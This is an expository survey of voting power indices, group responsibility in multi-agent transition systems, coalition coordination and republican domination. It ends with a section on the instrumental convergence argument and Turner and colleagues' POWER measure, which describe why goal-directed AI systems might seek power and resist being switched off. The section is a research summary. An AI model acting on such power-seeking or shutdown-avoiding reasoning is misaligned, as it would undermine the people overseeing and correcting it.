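Call a coalition winning if it can pass the bill. There are three such coalitions: {D, R}, {D, G} and all three parties. The other five, including the empty one, lose. A member is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. D is critical in all three, R only in {D, R} and G only in {D, G}. The classic measures use these counts in different ways:

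- The Shapley-Shubik index (1954) imagines the players joining a coalition one at a time in random order. A player's index is the probability that its arrival makes the coalition win.
- The Banzhaf index (1965) counts the coalitions in which a player is critical. The normalised version divides this by the total for all players.
- James Coleman's power to prevent action (1971) is the share of winning coalitions in which the player is critical.
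- Coleman's power to initiate action is the share of losing coalitions that the player could make winning by joining.

The three parties can arrive in six orders. In two of them, D arrives first and the second party completes the majority. In the other four, D completes it.

| Measure | D | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Power to prevent | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
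| Power to initiate | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The second and fourth rows agree only because there happen to be five critical memberships and five losing coalitions. D's power to prevent is 1 because no coalition can pass the bill without D.

The unnormalised Banzhaf measure, also known as the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, divides the number of coalitions in which a player is critical by the number of coalitions the other players could form. Here it gives 3/4 for D and 1/4 for each of the others. Each value is the probability that the party's vote decides the result if the other two parties vote by tossing coins.

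In a yes-or-no vote, a member's Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices are the same whether "winning" means passing the bill or blocking it, although Yazdanpanah and Dastani suggest that these indices have more to do with determining an outcome than with blocking it. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) explain why the Banzhaf index is the same in both cases. For every vote that a member decides by voting yes, there is exactly one that it decides by voting no, with everyone else's vote unchanged. Coleman's measures of the power to initiate action and the power to prevent it do depend on the direction, and they swap values if the outcome to be blocked is the bill's defeat.

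### Counting members instead of critical votes

Yazdanpanah and Dastani's structural degree measures how much of a minimal blocking coalition a group already makes up. If there are several minimal blocking coalitions, the group gets its largest share:

structural degree of C = the maximum of |C ∩ Ĉ| / |Ĉ| over all minimal blocking coalitions Ĉ.

The vertical bars stand for the number of members. In the congress, D has all five members of a minimal blocking coalition, so its degree is 1. R has three of the five members of {R, G} and G has two, so their degrees are 3/5 and 2/5.

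All four classic measures treat R and G alike because each needs the other to block the bill. Yazdanpanah and Dastani want to distinguish between them because they think the anti-war campaign in their example should invest more in R than in G. They also note that lobby groups support parties in proportion to the role each can play in a decision.

This reasoning is weak if the parties vote as blocs. Winning over R without G achieves nothing, and G can demand as much for its two votes as R can for its three. The reasoning is more convincing if members vote freely. A campaign that has won over three Republicans then needs two more votes from anyone, while one that has won over two Greens needs three more.

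The figures also depend on what counts as a member and on how the model treats split parties.

| Model of the congress | Minimal blocking coalitions | D | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members, voting by party, as the paper intends | {D} and {R, G} | 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Ten members, voting freely | any five members | 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Three parties, each counted as one player | {D} and {R, G} | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
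| The printed model, in which a split party stops the bill | any one Democrat, or any two of the others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If members vote freely, the figures for the three parties are as intended, but those for some other groups are not. For example, two Democrats and three Republicans could together block the bill, so their degree would be 1. If each party votes as a bloc, the same group's degree is 3/5.

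A split in one party can change another party's Shapley-Shubik index without changing its structural degree. Suppose two Republicans leave to form party T. D can now pass the bill with any one of three partners, so its index rises from 2/3 to 3/4. G's index falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although G still has two votes and a structural degree of 2/5.

#### Adding members and adding degrees

Adding members to a group never lowers its structural degree, because the group's overlap with each minimal blocking coalition cannot shrink. Adding members can, however, lower the functional degree. For example, the full surgical team of surgeon, assistant and anaesthetist has a functional degree of 0 but a structural degree of 1.

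The structural degree is also additive if there is a single smallest blocking coalition, because every degree is then a share of that coalition. The degrees of separate groups therefore add up to the degree of their union. In q2 of the launch example, b and c each have a degree of 1/2 and together have a degree of 1. In q0, where a can block alone, a group has a degree of 1 if it includes a and 0 otherwise. Additivity fails in the congress, where D and R have degrees of 1 and 3/5 but their union has a degree of 1.

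Because the structural degree takes a maximum, it also doesn't reflect how many blocking coalitions an agent belongs to. Preventing the patient's death requires the anaesthetist and at least one of the other two, just as passing the bill requires D and at least one other party. The Shapley-Shubik index is therefore 2/3 for the anaesthetist and 1/6 for each of the others. The structural degree is 1/2 for all three, although only the anaesthetist is indispensable. Yet it differs between R and G, which have the same blocking role.

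### Measures for groups

In 2010, Beisbart proposed ranking a player by the size of the smallest group that includes the player and could change the result. If all three parties intend to vote yes, D has rank 1 because it can defeat the bill alone. R and G each have rank 2 because they can defeat it together.

Under Beisbart's measure, a player can get a good rank by joining a group that could change the result without it. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2025), in *With a little help from my friends*, therefore count only groups in which every member is necessary. In one of their examples, the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and player 1 has already voted yes, so players 2 and 3 can complete a winning coalition. Player 8 can never affect the result, but Beisbart's measure gives it rank 3 because the group {2, 3, 8} can change the result. Under the stricter definition,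 player 8 has no rank, while players 6 and 7 have rank 4 because the smallest group in which they are necessary has four members.

Beisbart includes such players on the grounds that power should depend only on the opportunity others leave to a player. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio reply that the test of opportunity for a group should differ from the test for an individual.

They also give a quick way to calculate the stricter rank when a coalition is still losing. It removes the players who have already voted yes from each minimal winning coalition, then takes the size of the smallest remainder that includes the given player. This method needs a correction. If R has voted yes in the congress, the remainders are {D} and {D, G}, so the method gives G rank 2. But D can now pass the bill without G, so no group needs G and it should have no rank. Discarding any remainder that contains another remainder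 corrects this.

#### Partners for one outcome, rivals for the other

A group may be powerful without its members having any reason to work together. Aleandri and Dall'Aglio (2025), in *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games*, measure whether members are partners or rivals. For players i and j and a set T of other players who already agree, they calculate

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T),

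where v is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one. The result is 1 if T needs both players, −1 if either would be enough, and 0 otherwise. The index is an average over the possible sets T.

For R and G, T is either empty or {D}. If winning means passing the bill, the values are 0 and −1, because D needs only one partner. If winning means blocking it, the values are 1 and 0, because R and G need each other unless D opposes the bill. Weighting the two choices of T equally gives an index of −1/2 for passing and +1/2 for blocking, so R and G compete to help pass the bill but cooperate to block it. For D and R, the signs are reversed.

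For larger groups, Aleandri and Dall'Aglio average over every way of splitting the group in two. They also divide the index by the power the group would have as a single player, which gives a score from −1 to 1. R and G score −1 for passing the bill and +1 for blocking it.

Considering both winning and blocking also helps explain an example that Aleandri and Dall'Aglio present as a paradox. The minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {3, 5}. If players 3 and 4 merge, the merged player's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/6 higher than the sum of their separate indices. No losing coalition needs both of them to win, so Aleandri and Dall'Aglio see no intrinsic reason for player 3 to want the merger. But blocking does give player 3 a reason. Neither player can block alone, but together they can, since each minimal winning coalition contains at least one of them. The Shapley-Shubik index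 is the same for winning and blocking, so it reflects this gain.

### Rules for measuring a veto

Suppose ten people must all agree to a launch, so each can block it alone. Coleman's power to prevent is 1 for each of them, and the Shapley-Shubik index is 1/10. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is only 1/512, because one person's vote decides the result only if the other nine all vote yes, which is one of the 512 ways they can vote. That value is correct, but it seems low for someone who can stop any launch.

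Abizadeh and Vetta test power measures against five postulates about voters with a veto, whom they call blockers. Two postulates concern the minimum power of a blocker, and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails both. It also fails two that limit how much power a bloc containing blockers may have compared with its members' separate scores. For example, if a launch requires three people to agree, each has a score of 1/4, for a total of 3/4. If they merge into one player, the score rises to 1, even though the merger adds nothing to their ability to block, since each could already block alone.

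The Shapley-Shubik index violates only the stronger of the two postulates about blocs. It can produce a similar result when only one member has a veto over the bill. D and R have indices of 2/3 and 1/6, a total of 5/6, but if they merged, the new party could pass or defeat any bill alone and would have an index of 1.

The fifth postulate is the natural requirement that adding a new blocker should not change the other voters' relative power to help pass a bill. Suppose a president with a veto joins the vote in congress. D is still three times as powerful as R by the Banzhaf count, but D's Shapley-Shubik index rises from four times R's to five times. Abizadeh and Vetta report that the Shapley-Shubik index fails this postulate and the Penrose-Banzhaf measure satisfies it.

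Their own Recursive Measure satisfies all five. It gives a voter partial credit for supporting a result without deciding it. If all three parties vote yes, R is not decisive, but it would become decisive and score 1 if G switched to no. If R switched instead, it would be on the losing side and score 0. R's credit is the average of these scores, 1/2. D gets full credit because the bill would fail without it. Averaged over all eight possible votes, the measure is 5/6 for D and 17/48, or about 0.35, for each of the other parties.

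None of this implies that a bloc should always have at least as much power as its members had separately. Abizadeh and Vetta point out that members of a bloc lose the freedom to vote differently from one another, and that extra votes add little once the bloc has enough votes to win.

### Coalitions that are unlikely to form

The classic indices do not consider whether two parties would ever vote together. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, give each coalition a cohesion score κ, which can reflect ideology, business conflicts or legal restrictions. In their version of the Banzhaf measure, player i belongs to a coalition S with probability

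κ(S)ᵇ / the sum of κ(T)ᵇ over all coalitions T that include i.

The exponent b determines how strongly differences in cohesion matter. If every coalition has the same cohesion score, the result is the ordinary Penrose-Banzhaf measure. In an earlier formula, Lempp and Pitz (2017) define a coalition's cohesion as 1 minus the distance between its two members furthest apart on a left-right scale. Pitz and Ferraz apply their indices to the German Bundestag and the French Assemblée Nationale, where a party's power can change sharply if other parties refuse to work with it.

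Suppose D and R refuse to vote on the same side, so any coalition that contains both has a cohesion of 0, and all others have a cohesion of 1. D can join two coalitions, {D} and {D, G}, and is critical for passing the bill only in the second, which gives 1/2. G is critical in one of its three possible coalitions, which gives 1/3, and R is never critical. The normalised indices are as follows.

| Outcome that counts as winning | D | R | G |
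|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| The bill fails | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |

The refusal removes R's power to help pass the bill, because R would need D for that, but R can still block the bill with G. Without cohesion scores, the index was the same for passing and blocking. With them, it depends on which outcome counts as winning, so an analyst interested in vetoes cannot use an index calculated for passing bills.

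### Winning in a transition system

A multi-agent transition system has no built-in list of winning coalitions, so anyone applying a power index to it must first define "winning". Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value, which is called the Shapley-Shubik index in games where every coalition either wins or loses. They give three definitions of a responsible coalition. One is forward-looking and depends on whether the coalition has a strategy to avoid an event. The other two apply to a course of events that has already taken place.

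The game with two coins and two modes illustrates the forward-looking definition. The minimal coalitions that can prevent the coins from differing are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. If we count a coalition as winning when it can prevent this, player 3 has a share of 2/3 and players 1 and 2 have 1/6 each, the same split as among D, R and G.

Baier and colleagues warn against comparing these shares across different games, and the same caution applies to different states of one system. In the launch example, a has a share of 1 in preventing a launch for good in q0, while b and c each have a share of 1/2 in q2. Blocking requires one agent in q0 and two in q2, but the shares total 1 in both states. They show how control has been redistributed, but not that blocking has become harder.

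Players can also be states instead of agents. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) starts from one failed run of a system and considers which coalitions of states could have changed the result. A coalition wins if a player who controls its states has a winning strategy while the other states on the run keep the transitions they actually took. Suppose a starts the transfer in q0 but launches in q1. A different choice in either state alone would have prevented the launch, since a could have held forever. The two states therefore get 1/2 each, even though a made both choices.

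*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) applies the Shapley value to programs made of actors, components that communicate by sending messages. It uses safety games, in which one player wins if it can keep the system out of a set of bad states, starting from the initial state, whatever its opponent does. Finding the winner takes time proportional to the size of the model, but computing the Shapley value may require a separate test for every coalition.

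An index does not have to depend on winning. The crash shares that Mu and Najib calculate for the two cars are Shapley values in which a player's contribution can vary in size. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* describes the same approach in machine learning, where the players are a model's inputs and the index measures each input's influence on the output. According to the paper, such numbers may have no meaning of their own but can still rank the players.

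#### When winning means obeying the rules

*Power in Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Tennenholtz and Wooldridge, AAMAS 2009) applies the Banzhaf index to normative systems, which are sets of rules that forbid some actions in some states. A coalition wins if the multi-agent system meets its objective when the coalition's members obey the rules, even if nobody else does. The index then measures how much the objective depends on each agent's obedience, so a designer can use it to find agents whose disobedience would be especially damaging. The paper proves that computing the index is #P-complete in general, which makes it about as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult combinatorial problem.

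The difference between obeying a rule and having a strategy matters in the launch example. Suppose the rules forbid a from launching and b and c from approving a launch, but allow a to hand over control. The objective is that no launch ever happens. From q0, a's obedience alone is not enough, because a may hand over control and b or c may then approve a launch. All three must obey, so each has an index of 1/3. If the rules also forbade a from handing over control, a's obedience would be enough, and a's index would be 1.

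So b and c can have a positive index in q0, where they have no blocking power yet, because the calculation covers everything that could happen later under the rules. But their index would still be 1/3 if the transfer took a hundred steps instead of two.

### Combining a share with a distance

No published index appears to combine a member's share of blocking power with the acquisition distance in a single number. *Distant Group Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems* (Yazdanpanah and Dastani, 2016), the source of the furnace example, comes closest. Its degree gives a group a separate share for each number of steps. If the furnace starts empty, one worker is a third of the group that can light it in two steps and half of a group that can light it in three, and can light it alone in four. The worker's degree is therefore 1/3, 1/2 or 1, depending on whether a manager can wait two, three or four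 steps.

In q0 of the launch example, b and c have no strategy that works whatever a does, so b's degree under this measure is 0 for any number of steps. The two older degrees of {b} in q0 are also 0, the structural degree because a is the only minimal blocking coalition and the functional degree because b can never block alone. Yet b belongs to a pair that could block the launch two steps later.

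One could combine the older degrees by dividing the group's structural degree in each reachable state by one plus the number of steps needed to reach that state, then taking the largest result. This gives the following scores.

| Group | q0 | q1 | q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b} | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {b, c} | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {a} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores for {b, c} match its functional degree, b gets credit for its part in the pair, and the full group no longer scores 0. But anyone proposing such a measure would have to justify several choices.

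One question is how to weigh a larger share against a longer wait. Suppose an agent could be one of five necessary blockers after one step, or the only one after six. The formula gives 1/10 for the first position and 1/7 for the second, so the later position scores higher. If each step halved the value instead, the scores would be 1/10 and 1/64, and the earlier position would score higher despite its smaller share. The choice of formula can therefore change the ranking, which it could not do when only distances mattered.

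The measure would also need a rule for agents with several routes to power. Taking the maximum ignores all but the best route, while adding the routes together could count nearly the same opportunity many times. The structural degree also breaks down in states where the outcome cannot happen in the next step, such as the one with the locked launcher, so the formula fails there.

The hardest choice is how to treat agent a, whose two actions give b and c their power. The formula does not credit a for this, since a's score of 1 in q0 comes only from its own ability to block. If "winning" meant ensuring that the transfer takes place and no launch ever follows, all three agents would be necessary and each would have a Shapley share of 1/3. If it meant only getting the system to q2, a could do that alone, and b and c would have no share in acquiring the power they would then hold.

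## What a coalition must know and agree on

In q2 of the launch example, b and c can block the launch by both refusing, even if b does not know that the transfer is complete, the two cannot communicate, and c would prefer a launch. Whether they will actually refuse depends on what they know, whether they settle on the same plan, and whether each prefers to stick to it.

### Acting without seeing the state

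The models so far assume that every agent knows the current state. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and specifies which states each agent cannot tell apart. An agent must have the same actions available in indistinguishable states, since otherwise it could use its options to tell them apart. It must also follow a uniform strategy, which prescribes the same action in any two states the agent cannot distinguish.

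Suppose that b cannot tell q1, where the transfer is half done, from q2, where it is complete. Then b must have the options "approve" and "refuse" in both states, although neither has any effect in q1. Here b does not need to know which state it is in, because it can refuse in both. If c also refuses, there is no launch from q2.

Not knowing the current state is harmful when the two states require different actions. Suppose b has a single button. Pressing it in q1 completes the transfer unless a launches first, but pressing it in q2 approves the launch.

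| b's strategy | Result in q1, if a holds | Result in q2, if c refuses |
|---|---|---|
| press in both states | b and c gain control | launch |
| press in neither | a keeps control | no launch |
| press only in q1 | b and c gain control | no launch |

Only the last strategy both gains the power and uses it, but it is not uniform. The acquisition distance of {b, c} in q1 is still 1, which does not account for b having to recognise q2 on reaching it.

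#### The poisoned king

Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate their account with four leaders who visit a king. N and E carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison, while W and S carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of one cancels a gram of the other, but 4 grams of either left in the king's wine will kill him. N and E have access to his cup first, then W and S, and none of them sees what the others do. All four drop their pills into the wine, and the king dies from the 4 grams of antidote that remain.

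A group is responsible for the death if, at some point along the way, it had a uniform strategy to prevent the death and no smaller group within it did. Four groups meet this condition.

| Group | Plan that saves the king | Most that can be left over |
|---|---|---|
| N and S | neither drops a pill | 3 grams |
| E and S | neither drops a pill | 3 grams |
| W and S | only W drops a pill | 3 grams |
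| N, E and W | only E drops a pill | 3 grams |

According to the paper, N and W are not a responsible group because they lack the necessary knowledge. If they knew that E would drop his pill, they could save the king by keeping theirs. But if E keeps his pill and S drops his, at least 4 grams of antidote remain whatever N and W do, so knowing E's choice would not help them. They fail because of what outsiders may do rather than what they themselves cannot see. The list of responsible groups would be the same if W and S could see exactly what was in the cup, since each of the four plans works without anyone looking in it.

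#### Memory

These strategies are also memoryless, which means an agent's action depends only on what it can see now. Memory would solve b's problem with the button if b saw the transfer begin, because b could press once and never again. Memory would not help if b came on shift halfway through and did not know whether a colleague had already pressed.

Hidden information makes a coalition's power harder to compute. With full information, the backward search can choose the best action in each state separately. A uniform strategy requires each agent to act the same way in states it cannot tell apart, so the best action in one state may be ruled out by its effect in another. Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that checking whether a group is responsible is "Δ₂ᴾ-complete". A computer could do it in reasonable time only if it could also get instant answers to problems whose solutions are easy to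 check but may be hard to find.

Even so, a program can always finish the check, because a finite model has only finitely many memoryless strategies. If agents remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can settle every case, because the impossibility result for probabilistic systems applies even without probabilities. A checker restricted to memoryless strategies is therefore practical, but it can underestimate what agents with memory can achieve, as it would with b. The modeller can fix this by adding limited memory to the states, for instance by having b's screen show whether b has pressed.

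### Being able to block and knowing how

A coalition can have a uniform strategy that works without knowing that it works. Suppose agent b can stop a launch by cutting the red wire in one state and the blue wire in another, but cannot tell the states apart. "Always cut the red wire" is a uniform strategy, and it works if the system is in the first state. Yazdanpanah and colleagues require a strategy to succeed only from the actual state, so b counts as able to block the launch in the first state even though b can only guess which wire to cut.

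*Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) uses a stricter notion called know-how. A coalition knows how to achieve something if one joint action achieves it in every situation the coalition cannot rule out. Having a way to block an outcome, knowing that such a way exists, and knowing how to block are therefore three different conditions. In the wire example, b meets the first two, because in each state one of the wires works, and b knows this. But b does not know which wire works, and so does not know how to block the launch.

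The stricter notion can understate a coalition's power. If b and c cannot tell q1 from q2 in the first version of the example, they do not know how to block in q2, because nothing they do blocks the launch in q1. Yet they would lose nothing by refusing, and in q2 refusing would block the launch.

Know-how also depends on what members tell each other. In an example from Naumov and Tao, three agents vote on where the system goes next. Agents a and b have a majority, but each cannot tell the present state from another possible state, so neither knows which way to vote. By combining what they know, they can rule out both alternatives. Naumov and Tao count this as know-how because they credit a coalition with everything that follows from its members' combined knowledge. Under this assumption, adding members never reduces what a coalition knows how to achieve.

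The assumption suits the self-driving cars that Naumov and Tao have in mind, which are expected to share traffic data, but not people who have never met or members who distrust each other's reports. Yazdanpanah and colleagues leave communication out of their model. If c can tell q1 from q2 and b cannot, the coalition's ability to block the outcome depends on whether c can get a message to b in time.

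### Plans that fail when mixed

Suppose W and S both want to save the king and know that his cup contains 4 grams of poison. If only W drops a pill into the cup, 1 gram of poison is left. If only S drops one, 1 gram of antidote is left. If both drop their pills, 4 grams of antidote remain, and if neither does, the 4 grams of poison remain. The king survives only if exactly one of them drops a pill, so W and S have two joint actions that block his death. But if W follows one of these plans and S follows the other, either both drop their pills or neither does, and the king dies. This could be how the king in the story died.

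If each decided by tossing a coin, the king would die half the time. The odds get worse with more members. Ten people who had to choose the same one of two plans by tossing coins would succeed, on average, once in 512 attempts. Yet each coalition has full blocking power. In the launch example, b and c don't have this problem because there is only one way to block. More generally, a coalition needs no agreement if every mixture of its blocking joint actions also blocks.

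Better information can make coordination harder. When W and S cannot see into the cup, they know only that it holds between 0 and 4 grams of poison. "Only W drops a pill" is the one plan that works in every case, so two careful reasoners would both choose it. If they can see that the cup holds 4 grams, a second plan is just as good, and they need to agree on which to follow.

Guelev (2020), in *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives*, distinguishes a coalition's decision from separate decisions by its members that happen to coincide. Both may consist of exactly the same actions, so a system's transitions do not show whether its agents agreed. His formal language therefore records, for every step, both the joint action and how the agents divide into coalitions. It can also express that a group can enforce an outcome provided the outsiders move as a coalition,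 which matters if only some outside coalitions are attractive enough to form.

Guelev points out that the logic ATL most naturally fits permanent coalitions with one shared objective. That is a demanding condition for b and c in q2, because they can refuse forever only if neither ever comes to prefer another option.

### Members who gain by leaving

A minimal blocking coalition can no longer block if any member leaves, so an opponent needs to win over only one of them. If b and c must both refuse to block a launch, a can get the launch by persuading whichever is easier to persuade. If a third agent, d, could also refuse and any two refusals were enough to block, a would have to win over two of the three.

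But spare members create a different problem. Suppose each agent gains 3 if the launch is stopped and loses 1 by refusing.

- If b and c must both refuse, each gains 2 by doing so. Leaving saves the cost of 1 but gives up the 3, so both stay.
- If b, c and d all refuse and two refusals are enough, each also gains 2. But any one of them could leave the work to the others and gain 3. If two of them reason this way, the launch goes ahead.

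Minimal coalitions thus resist free-riding but are easy to break up from outside. The functional degree, which favours minimal coalitions, reflects neither fact.

*Dynamic Coalitions in Games on Graphs with Preferences over Temporal Goals*, by Yilmaz, Kulkarni and Topcu (2025), treats choosing partners and choosing actions as one problem. In each round, a leader either acts alone or proposes a joint action to one partner. The partner accepts if the proposal guarantees it an outcome no worse than the one it could guarantee itself by opting out. The other players act independently. Yilmaz and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a strategy for the leader in time polynomial in the size of the game.

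The test uses three robot arms that move four blocks among three places on a table. Each arm controls its own blocks and ranks the same three goals, such as reaching one arrangement and later another. Arm 1 leads. Arm 2's preferences are close to arm 1's, and arm 3's conflict with them. A fixed partnership between arms 1 and 2 cannot guarantee arm 1's favourite goal, because arm 3 could disrupt the plan by picking up one of its own blocks. So arm 1 works with arm 2 for two rounds, with arm 3 for one, and then with arm 2 again. Arm 3 accepts because at that point it cannot guarantee any of the goals alone, and the joint plan guarantees one.

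In another solution, arm 1 works with arm 3 in three of the four rounds, and the arms reach all three goals. Shared preferences therefore don't reliably predict who will work with whom. An agent who can disrupt a plan may be the most useful partner for one round, even if it wants something else in the long run, so a blocking coalition may last only until its members have better options. Like members who fear being expelled next, agents decide what to agree to based on what they expect later.

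People sometimes fail to act together even though nobody tries to stop them, so the political scientist Keith Dowding warns against inferring from a group's powerlessness that someone powerful is holding it back. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) replies that the powerful often make it harder for others to act together, sometimes without intending to. Its examples are American employers who face only mild penalties for breaking the laws that protect union organisers, and racist attitudes that kept striking white workers in the South from joining with black workers. In the launch example, a could cut the line between b and c. The pair would still have the same blocking power in q2, but it would be much harder to use.

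### Groups that nobody has formed

If a set of people has power whenever its members could block or force something together, then very many sets have power. For example, if any two of 100 people could overpower you together, though none could alone, then 4,950 pairs have that power. Political philosophers have argued over whether this makes everyone unfree.

The argument concerns republicanism, a theory of freedom unrelated to the party in the congress example. According to Philip Pettit, its best-known defender, people are unfree if someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices, whether or not that person ever uses it. Pettit calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit explains domination by starting with a single choice, a set of options that a person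 can realise or not as they wish, although what ultimately matters is whether the person is free.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, asks what happens when the power belongs to several people together. In his example, there are three masters and a slave, and any two masters must cooperate to interfere. In the first case, Master 1 is ready to interfere and the other two are not. Masters 2 and 3 then each dominate the slave, because a change of mind by either would be enough. In the second case, none of the three wants to interfere. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, for two reasons:

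- The slave has reason to stay in the masters' good graces in both cases. Republicans treat this need to please the powerful as a sign of unfreedom.
- The only thing that protects the slave in the second case is the masters' goodwill. Republicans hold that goodwill never makes anyone free, since only an external check on the powerful can do that.

Simpson compares two versions of a case in which a Dalit man breaks caste rules by drawing water from a village well. The man can fight off one attacker but not two. In the first version, an angry Brahmin is looking for an accomplice, so the man is at the mercy of the bystanders. In the second, every villager has come to reject caste, so he is safe, but only their convictions have changed. Simpson concludes that, by republican standards, the man is still unfree, and so is everyone else who lives among people who could combine against them.

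#### Holding everyone else fixed

Simpson considers a reply based on a test that the philosopher Niko Kolodny attributes to republicans but does not endorse. The test is to suppose that B wants to interfere with A, while everything else, including what everyone else wants, stays fixed as far as possible. B dominates A only if B would then succeed. This resembles the check for a critical voter in the power indices, which also changes one agent's choice at a time.

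| Case | Verdict of Kolodny's test | Simpson's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Master 1 is willing | Masters 2 and 3 each dominate the slave | the same |
| No master is willing | nobody dominates the slave | the masters jointly dominate the slave |

Under this test, unformed groups do not dominate anyone, but the test also undermines the republican account of government. Pettit holds that citizens are free from domination by the state because they could resist it together, yet no single citizen could resist it while everyone else stayed passive. Simpson argues that if the people nevertheless have this power before they organise, then so do other unformed groups, and the people themselves could turn on any individual.

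Lovett and Pettit reject this conclusion in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019). They say it would also follow from a "coalition problem" that Dowding raised in 2011. They distinguish several ways people can do together what none could do alone. Consumers change prices without any common purpose, while a corporation has procedures that give it lasting aims. Between these are teams, whose members coordinate for one limited purpose, such as a boycott. A potential team is a set of people who might do this but have not.

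Lovett and Pettit define freedom in terms of what individuals or suitably organised groups can do to a person, which seems to exclude a set of strangers. Citizens act as a team when they campaign and vote, but they have no routine arrangements for resisting a government that ignores elections. So the people, like the strangers, seem to be only a potential team when it matters most. A republican who thinks the people have the power to resist such a government therefore has to explain why other potential teams do not have similar power over individuals.

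Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett give a different answer. Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, describe it as a moderate version of republican freedom that depends on whether one can ignore another's possible interference. On this view, the remote chance that strangers will combine against you need not make you unfree. But the view requires a rule for what one may ignore. If low probability were enough, a slave with a reliably kind master would also be free, which is the conclusion republicans developed their theory to deny.

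Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible, but want people to be as safe as possible if someone does want to interfere, however unlikely that is. This suggests that one could test whether a group has the power to interfere by supposing that every member wants to, then asking how likely they are to succeed given what they know and how they can communicate. The kind master would certainly succeed, but a thousand strangers who each kept the wish to themselves probably would not.

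Even with this test, republicans still face the problem of Simpson's masters, since three people who know each other could easily combine. The test also makes the people's power over the state a matter of degree, and a government can reduce that power by stopping citizens from communicating. That seems right, but it means the people's power depends on more than their numbers.

### Which uses survive

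Yazdanpanah and Dastani intend their degrees to describe a group's potential before it forms, without claiming that its members have agreed on anything or already have power over anyone. The objection therefore does not refute the formal measures, but it does show that having some acquirable power is unremarkable, since a great many sets of agents have it.

The measures are most reliable when they show that a group cannot do something. If b and c could not block a launch even with full information and perfect coordination, they cannot block it with less. This conclusion holds only if the model includes every action they might take, and reaching it requires a test of whether the group can block at all. The functional degree is not a suitable test, because it is 0 both for groups that cannot block and for groups that can block with members to spare.

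Someone who wants a launch to be easy to stop can also still compare designs by how many agents have to act under each set of rules, what those agents must be able to see, and whether they need to agree on a plan. The count of conspirators in the take-grant model is useful in the same way, even though most possible conspiracies will never form.

The anti-war campaign can also use the measures, because it does not have to wait for a group to form on its own. It can tell the members the state of the system, name one plan and try to change what they gain by leaving. The effort required depends on how much of this work remains.

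Assigning blame is harder to defend. Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose using their account to decide how a group's members should share a penalty, and they assign S half of the responsibility for the king's death and the other three leaders a sixth each. Part of S's share comes from the group of W and S, who could have saved the king by having only W drop a pill. But the two acted independently and had no chance to agree on this plan.

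## Why goal-directed agents would seek controlling positions

Agents that could acquire blocking power may not want it, but according to a well-known argument, many agents would want power of some kind, because money, energy, information and freedom of action help with almost any goal. They would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would end their efforts. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this as the "instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue means that serve many goals in many situations. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the idea to AI systems that plan strategically, and worries that they would try to gain and keep power even against people who wanted to stop them.

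### POWER as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the argument into mathematical form. Their model is a transition system with a single agent, in which chance may help determine the next state. A goal R gives every state a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about the future, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Let V*(R, s) be the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent with goal R can expect from state s. The measure, which they write in capitals, is

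POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V*(R, s) − R(s) over all goals R.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have.

The calculation is easy if γ is close to 1, so that only the state in which the agent finally settles matters. Suppose the agent can settle in any of k states, whose rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest reward is below x with probability xᵏ, so its average is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). The average is 1/2 with one state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Each further state adds less, so the second adds 1/6 and the tenth adds 1/110.

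In the launch example, suppose b and c would always refuse a launch once they had control. Agent a's POWER is then as follows.

| State | Where a can make the system settle | a's POWER | Can a block the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0: a holds the control | q0, q1, q2 or qL | 4/5 | yes |
| q1: the transfer is half done | q1, q2 or qL | 3/4 | yes |
| q2: b and c hold the control | q2 | 1/2 | no |
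| qL: the launch has happened | qL | 1/2 | no |

Agent a has slightly less POWER in q1 than in q0, because it can no longer return to q0, but it can block the launch equally well in both.

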